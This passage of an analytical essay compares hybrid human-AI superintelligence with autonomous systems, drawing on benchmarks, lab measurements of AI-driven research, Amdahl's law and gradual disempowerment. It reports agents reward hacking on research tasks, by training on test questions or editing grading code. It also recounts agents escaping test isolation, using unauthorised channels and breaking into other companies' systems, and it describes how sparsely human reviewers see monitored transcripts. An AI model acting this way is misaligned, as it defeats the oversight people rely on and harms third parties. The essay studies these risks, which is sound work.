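The agent never saw the results of Nvidia's Nemotron or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so it could not have tailored the tasks to their weaknesses. Detailed direction therefore seems to have made the benchmark harder for AI models in general.

The effect was smaller on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether AI avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version built from one sentence and 84.4 on the version built with detailed direction.

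With only ten tasks per benchmark, small differences mean little. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 9.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 13. Muse Spark's drop of 5.6 points with a one-sentence instruction could easily be chance, as could Opus 5's 6.3 on Graveyard Bench. Muse Spark's drop of 46.5 points with detailed direction is much too large to be chance, but the true effect is probably a little smaller, because the researchers picked the version on which Muse Spark scored lowest.

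The cause of the large drop is less clear. The researchers ran the undirected agent only once and compared both benchmarks with that run. The agent had picked its own subject, so the "no direction" scores come from a different benchmark, and it might have picked a harder subject in another run. The detailed instructions also came with better source material, which may have helped the agent as much as the instructions did.

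An experiment on a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, isolates the effect of the researchers' advice. The benchmark tests whether AI can repair faults that make a model train badly without producing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches and advised one to make the task take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the advised branch and 88.1 on the best from the other, while Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8.

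Both branches had the same subject and source material, so the advice probably explains the difference in their results. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that a person can rescue an agent's research when it gets stuck, though it comes from one run.

These experiments show that the agent did better with an expert than alone. Because nobody built a benchmark without the agent, they don't show that the expert did better with the agent than alone, which complementarity would also require. The experiments also measured difficulty, which is only part of what makes a benchmark valuable. The same model that created a benchmark judged whether it was useful.

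Li and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since they write that co-improvement looks like the fastest and safest way to superintelligence. To their credit, they expect the need for human direction to change as models improve, and they offer AutoBenchmark as a way to track that change.

### Can AI police its own research?

Li and colleagues also tested how well AI models detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might train a model on the test questions or edit the program that marks its work. HackBench consists of 169 records of AI agents cheating while doing machine-learning research. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat.

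The best detector overall, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73 per cent of the cheating commands in each record. About 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were really cheats.

This supports the view that AI should not be the only check on AI research. No human reviewers took the test, so it does not show that people would do better, and a typical record is more than a million characters long, which would take a person a long time to read. The test may also differ from real research, because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it and the researchers had an AI model insert cheating into 128 of the records. Because every record contained a cheat, the test could not measure how often a detector would accuse an honest agent.

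### Training AI to work with people

Weston and Foerster had called for training aimed at collaboration, and Li and colleagues began with coding. Developers usually train coding models on complete task descriptions with automatic tests, but real users leave out details, change their minds and complain when a fix doesn't work. Records of such conversations are scarce, and few include a reliable way to check the final answer.

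The researchers' method, AutoInteract, uses simulated users. To build them, the researchers took records of real people working with coding agents and had a language model predict what each person would write next. Software compared the predictions with the real messages and rewrote the model's instructions to make the simulation more lifelike. Another step created a profile of each person's habits, such as how vague they were and how often they objected.

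AutoInteract turns ordinary programming tasks into conversations with a simulated user. If the task is to sort a shop's orders by date and put the cancelled ones last, the simulated user might at first ask only for sorting, then mention cancelled orders after seeing the program. The simulated user knows the solution but must not reveal it, and the final program must still pass the task's original tests.

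The researchers kept a conversation only if the model they were training scored at most 40 per cent on it and a stronger model at least 70 per cent. This made the conversations difficult but not impossible. When a conversation failed the checks, an AI controller could revise it up to five times, for example by removing a hint that gave away too much.

Two sizes of Alibaba's model Qwen3.5 were tested on programming problems spread over several messages. Training raised the smaller model's success rate from 23.0 to 43.2 per cent and the larger one's from 37.2 to 50.6 per cent. Training on the same source tasks in the usual single-message form raised the rates only to 36.7 and 38.0 per cent.

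A second test, SWE-Together, uses 109 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions with coding agents. After the training, the larger model's success rate rose from 34.9 to 38.5 per cent, or about eight more successes in 218 attempts. But the simulated users had to correct it slightly more, so working with it took no less effort.

Imitating real people made little difference on the multi-message problems. When the researchers replaced the lifelike users with a generic one, the smaller model scored 42.7 per cent, almost the same as before. The lifelike users helped more on SWE-Together, where they raised the share of tasks the model solved reliably from 12.8 to 16.5 per cent. Screening the training conversations with automatic tests mattered much more. Without it, the score on multi-message problems fell to 34.4 per cent. This makes the method harder to extend to research, much of which has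 no such tests.

No real person took part in these coding tests, in either training or the final measurement. The results show that a model can learn to follow instructions that arrive gradually, as any research assistant must, but not that it can help a scientist choose a better experiment. The researchers also did not measure whether people learned anything from working with the agents, although learning on both sides distinguishes co-improvement from ordinary use of AI.

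In a separate experiment on writing, people helped without working alongside the AI. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared sections of published research papers with AI-written versions, and chose the AI versions in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons. Training a model on these judgements would make it write even more like AI. Li and colleagues therefore had another model revise the marking criteria until the human originals scored higher, then trained Qwen on the new criteria. In a blind comparison using their own papers, they preferred the retrained model's writing to the original model's by 16 to 2.

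This assumes that the published versions were better, and the researchers were judging their own method. But if the method works, people can supply the standard through what they have already written, which takes less of their time than being involved in every step.

### How much people still did in 2026

Laboratory tests cannot show how much AI contributes to AI research in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this contribution requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. Most of the available figures are therefore self-reported.

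In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this figure is based on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works entirely by itself. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

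By August, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or higher. About a quarter was at level 4 and none was at level 5, which left at least 64 per cent at level 3. Close collaboration was therefore by far the most common arrangement, but the share at level 4 had grown from almost nothing in six months. People at level 4 supervise the work, and they usually contribute less to it than people who direct it closely.

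Anthropic also used Claude to do the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

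Humans check less of the agents' work than the word "supervises" suggests. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time. Each week, an AI monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work, or one or two in every 1,000, and about 50 of the flagged transcripts went to human reviewers. Only about one transcript in every one or two million therefore reached a reviewer this way. Staff who assign work to the agents presumably also see some of the results, but they can't be reading most of what the agents do.

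METR made a more independent assessment in November, after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR thought that much of the increase came from using AI. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted parts of the report.

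METR's estimate supports part of Weston and Foerster's claim about speed, because people with AI seem to be making faster progress than people with weaker AI did a year earlier. It does not show that collaboration is faster than AI working alone, though AI alone does not yet seem to be a serious alternative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

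Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In May METR reviewed a survey used in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. gentic.news describes another poll, in which the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased output about fourfold. Even if that estimate is right, progress may have increased by less, since some of the extra experiments and code may not be worth much.

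OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Such a system may still save a great deal of time, but its successes are partly human work.

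Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, the same month, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People were setting OpenAI's research priorities at the time, so human participation did not by itself prevent the attack, though it did allow people to stop the training afterwards.

In an outside test reported in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the failure fits the pattern in AutoBenchmark, where an agent could carry out every step but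 produce something of little use.

Anthropic calls the missing ability "research taste", the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that in June the company saw this as the main gap keeping people involved. The gap may already be closing for smaller decisions. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These are again the company's own figures, and choosing the next step is much easier than choosing the project. But the advice that rescued SilentTrain Bench was also about how to proceed with a project someone had already chosen, so agents may soon be able to work out that kind of advice themselves.

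## How it differs from autonomous superintelligence

A hybrid network and an autonomous superintelligence could run on the same AI models and work on the same problems, but only the hybrid's results would get worse without people. That dependence affects how fast each system can work, how safe it is, and how long it is likely to last. Whether a system depends on people is a separate question from whether it is one mind or many, although people often confuse the two.

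### Speed

Suppose a project takes 100 days when people do all of it. If machines take over 90 days' worth of the work and do it 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the hybrid system finishes in 10.9 days, about nine times faster than people alone. A fully autonomous system that did everything 100 times faster would finish in one day.

In general, if people keep a share f of the work at the old pace and machines do the rest s times faster, the project takes f + (1 − f)/s of its old time. The speed-up is therefore

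1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. If people keep 10 per cent of the work, even infinitely fast machines cannot make the project more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel.

| Share people keep | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
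|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

In the 100-day project, people do a tenth of the original work but now account for 92 per cent of the time. Making the machines ten times faster again would save less than a day, whereas halving the time people take would save five days. Faster machines therefore make it more tempting to remove people from the process.

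The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed. Profitable firms therefore involve few people in trading decisions, which makes it hard to step in when something breaks. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, an American firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

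The formula overstates the relative slowdown from keeping people involved when other parts of the work are slow too. Suppose 20 of the 100 days are spent waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory, which computers cannot speed up. The hybrid then needs 10 + 20 + 0.7 = 30.7 days, and the autonomous system needs 20 + 0.8 = 20.8. The hybrid takes about one and a half times as long, compared with eleven times as long in the original example.

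A network can also run many projects in parallel, so ten teams could finish ten projects in the same 10.9 days. This doesn't help when each project needs the result of the previous one, as when AI systems design their own successors.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines generation time as the time it takes to go from one system to its improved successor. In his model, ability can grow without limit by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first generation took six months, the next three, the next six weeks, and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. A human decision in every generation would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out growth without limit by a fixed date.

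A minimum time per generation is a limited safeguard. If people took a month over each generation and each generation doubled some measure of ability, that measure would still rise 4,096-fold in a year. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, even without people involved. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. If a training run lasts 90 days, a two-week human review lengthens the cycle by only 16 per cent.

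People could also keep up by making fewer, larger decisions. In the flood network, approving 1,000 road closures at six minutes each takes 100 hours. Approving ten district plans instead, at an hour each, takes 10 hours and raises the upper limit on the speed-up tenfold. Anthropic is making this kind of shift as Claude "leads" a growing share of its research.

This loses some of what people contribute. The bus driver who knew about the farm track might never see the decision her knowledge would have changed. Mistakes also go unchecked for longer. If a machine goes wrong at a random point, it builds an average of about five more steps on the mistake when people check every ten steps, and about 500 when they check every 1,000. People who stop handling individual closures may also get worse at judging a plan that contains a hundred of them.

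People can probably keep control of the goals with little loss of speed, because each decision about goals is already a large one. Whether to protect the villagers' houses or the farmers' fields is one choice, and it can take a week without slowing a project that lasts a year. A hybrid superintelligence also requires people to stay involved in the problem-solving, which slows the work far more.

### Safety

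The usual argument for hybrids is that people inside the system can steer and stop it. Michelucci wanted a kill switch, and Weston and Foerster expect researchers who take part in every step to notice when the work becomes harmful.

People can also stop a hybrid by refusing to work, which would not stop an autonomous system. Someone might disable a kill switch, but a network that cannot solve its problems without people cannot continue if they refuse. Enough people would have to refuse at once, since one contributor in a million changes nothing by leaving. People doing microtasks may not even know there is anything to refuse.

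The main objection is that people may approve what they do not understand. Suppose an agent works 100 times faster than a person, and a person can check work ten times faster than they can do it. One day of the agent's output then takes a person ten days to check. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to be far too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

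Gwern adds that people check a system less as they come to trust it, and that the system's summary of a plan may leave out the most important drawback. Debate and amplification are meant to solve this problem, but neither has done so on realistic tasks.

Oversight can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

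People could have stopped the tests earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

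This is good evidence that capable agents can exceed the scope people give them. It also shows that the authority to stop a system is of little use to people who do not realise what it is doing. It is much weaker evidence about hybrids, because these were autonomous agents that people supervised but that did not need people for any of the work. They also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. A network that needed a human contribution at every step might have stalled long before it reached another company's servers.

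That depends on why the network needs people. If people are included only because a rule requires it, agents that can bypass a technical barrier may be able to bypass the rule too. They might also treat a message from another agent as a person's permission. OpenAI found that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

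OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In that time, an agent that works 100 times faster than a person could do 50 hours of human work. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. A fast hybrid would probably need similar automatic safeguards that people set in advance, as on a power grid.

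The people in a hybrid system can make it more dangerous as well as safer. A hybrid whose owners want to start a panic is more dangerous than an autonomous system with good goals. But nobody yet knows how to ensure an autonomous superintelligence has good goals, and its designers might get only one attempt. With a hybrid, people have more chances to notice a mistake, at least while they still understand the work.

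### Whether people would stay in the loop

Even a safe hybrid is of limited use if competition soon pushes the people out. Gwern's 2016 essay responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give information and leave the decision to a person, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it, while a self-driving car is an agent.

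Gwern argues that agents will replace tools because people want results more than advice, and because an agent does not have to wait for anyone. He also claims that acting makes machines more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next, and how long to think about a question, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

He offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, at least with enough data to learn from, because an agent has all of a tool's options, including only giving advice, and some extra ones. The same reasoning favours hybrids, since a network that includes people can always leave a decision to the machine. But extra options help only if the network knows when to use them, and consulting people takes time. The proof therefore does little to settle whether a hybrid is better than an autonomous machine. Keeping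 people in the network makes sense if their contribution is worth the delay, and chess shows that this can change within a couple of decades.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how the same pressure could affect a whole society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them.

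If AI does the work instead, this dependence ends and the deliberate influence weakens too. Workers who are easy to replace cannot strike effectively, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. It requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor a plot by machines, and they believe it could become irreversible.

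People could lose influence gradually. For example, two companies start at the same size. One insists on human oversight and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other hands most decisions to AI and grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years the second company has 85 per cent of their combined business. The first has still grown almost sevenfold, so its staff might feel that all is well. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of the decisions shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

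Hybrids are especially vulnerable when people expect machines to take over a job, because fewer people then train for it and fewer firms pay for the training. The human part of the hybrid could therefore decline years before machines are ready to replace it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike, protest and change laws, and they may do so in response to what they *expect* AI to do. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is still right that nobody can assume the public will stay passive, but the conflict he predicts could end with people either keeping their role or losing it faster.

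#### Law, liability and customers

Laws can require a person's involvement even when it is inefficient. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if the effects are legal or similarly serious. A company could try to comply by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Such laws protect individuals who want a loan or a job, but they do not give people a part in scientific research or in planning for floods.

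Liability gives companies a reason to check what their machines do. In 2024, for instance, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. But this incentive weakens as machines improve. Suppose each mistake costs a company $1 million, and a human reviewer who costs $200 per case catches half of them. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer saves the company an average of $500 per case, which is more than she costs. If it errs once in 10,000 cases, she saves only $50 per case, and the company loses money by employing her. If reviewers caused more errors than they caught, liability would give companies a reason to remove them.

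Many people will presumably still want a human nurse, teacher or judge, because the person is part of what they value. But someone who wants a flood forecast or a new drug mainly wants it to work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. The preference for humans probably protects some occupations better than it protects the human part of a problem-solving network.

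#### Agreements to slow down

An agreement among competitors could remove much of the pressure, since a company that keeps people involved would not fall behind rivals that do the same. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

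Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies then publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on 12 September. A few days later, ABC News pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting this into practice is harder. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments.

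By early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord had agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

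UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training run of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, even a complete six-week halt would delay progress by little more than a third of a doubling period. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient and wants a federal law that requires risk assessments before each training run, outside audits, and independent experts inside the companies.

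These measures would keep people involved as inspectors, which could make AI safer, but none requires people to help solve problems. A proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day is more relevant to hybrids. They suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. How much people can add depends heavily on this gap, as it did for the two forecasters in the river example. Such a limit could therefore preserve a hybrid for as long as the limit held. It would need a way to measure the gap and enough countries to enforce the limit, and neither existed in late 2026.

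For now, the pressure to remove people looks stronger than the forces against it, because the agreements are new and mostly voluntary and the laws cover only some decisions. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. Unlike an autonomous system, a hybrid would therefore need continuing protection to stay hybrid.

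### One mind or many

An autonomous superintelligence can be a group of many machines that can work without humans, although people often picture it as one enormous mind and a hybrid as a crowd.

The philosophers Daniel Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligent model. They base this argument on how science works. For decades most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept looking and found in the 1980s that bacteria were responsible. A single mind, or a group whose members all thought alike, might have dropped the bacterial explanation.

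They also draw on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones, because where one member gets stuck, another can continue. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem reveals little about real groups. A varied group can also include both cautious members and members who pursue long shots, while a single researcher would find it hard to do both.

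These arguments sound much like Michelucci's, but the teams that Singer and Garzino Demo describe consist entirely of AI agents. They write that "nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features." They even expect machines to benefit more from diversity than people do, because disagreement among people takes time and causes friction. The largest version they imagine is an entire scientific community of AI agents, in which some groups publish results, others try to replicate them, and artificial funding agencies decide which work to support.

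Whether a system is one or many and whether it needs people are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | One machine system | Many machine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Needs people | Engelbart's architect with a computer "clerk" | Michelucci's network with many different AI agents |
| Does not need people | A single superintelligent model | Singer and Garzino Demo's community of AI agents |

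Diversity among machines could weaken one of the best arguments for including people, which is that people make different mistakes from machines. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to create such diversity. Developers can add randomness to a model's answers, instruct copies of one model to reason as, say, an economist and a political theorist, or build models with different designs and training data. Only the last seems likely to produce independent errors. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a model criticising its own work usually has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it did the work. Copies with different instructions would probably share those gaps too.

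So far, people seem to add more variety than another model does, as in Shi and colleagues' safety experiment. That advantage could disappear if developers tried to build models that think differently from one another, but they have had little commercial reason to do so.

Having many AI systems does not by itmake AI safe. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if many systems compete and none ever tries to take over. The systems could check one another, as supporters of institutional alignment hope, but they could do so without keeping any role for people.

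### If people withdraw

Designers could check whether a network still needs its people by letting the machines work alone on a sample of problems and comparing their results with those of the full network. The test would be worth repeating regularly, because a hybrid could become autonomous without anyone deciding that it should. Going back would be much harder, because by the time people wanted their role again, they might have lost the necessary skills and have no trained successors.

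| | Hybrid human-machine superintelligence | Autonomous superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 1/f times the old pace if people keep a share f of the work | Depends on machines, physical experiments and manufacturing |
| How people can stop it | By using controls, or by refusing to work if enough of them do so | Only by using controls that the system cannot get round |
| Main dangers | People approve what they do not understand, or use the network to do harm | The system pursues harmful goals, its own or its owners', too fast for anyone to respond |
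| Stability | Competition favours removing people as machines improve | No pressure to bring people back unless laws or agreements create it |
| Form | Many people with one machine system or many | One machine system or many |
| If people withdraw | Results fall below the superintelligent level, or work stops | Work continues, and people lose whatever influence they had |
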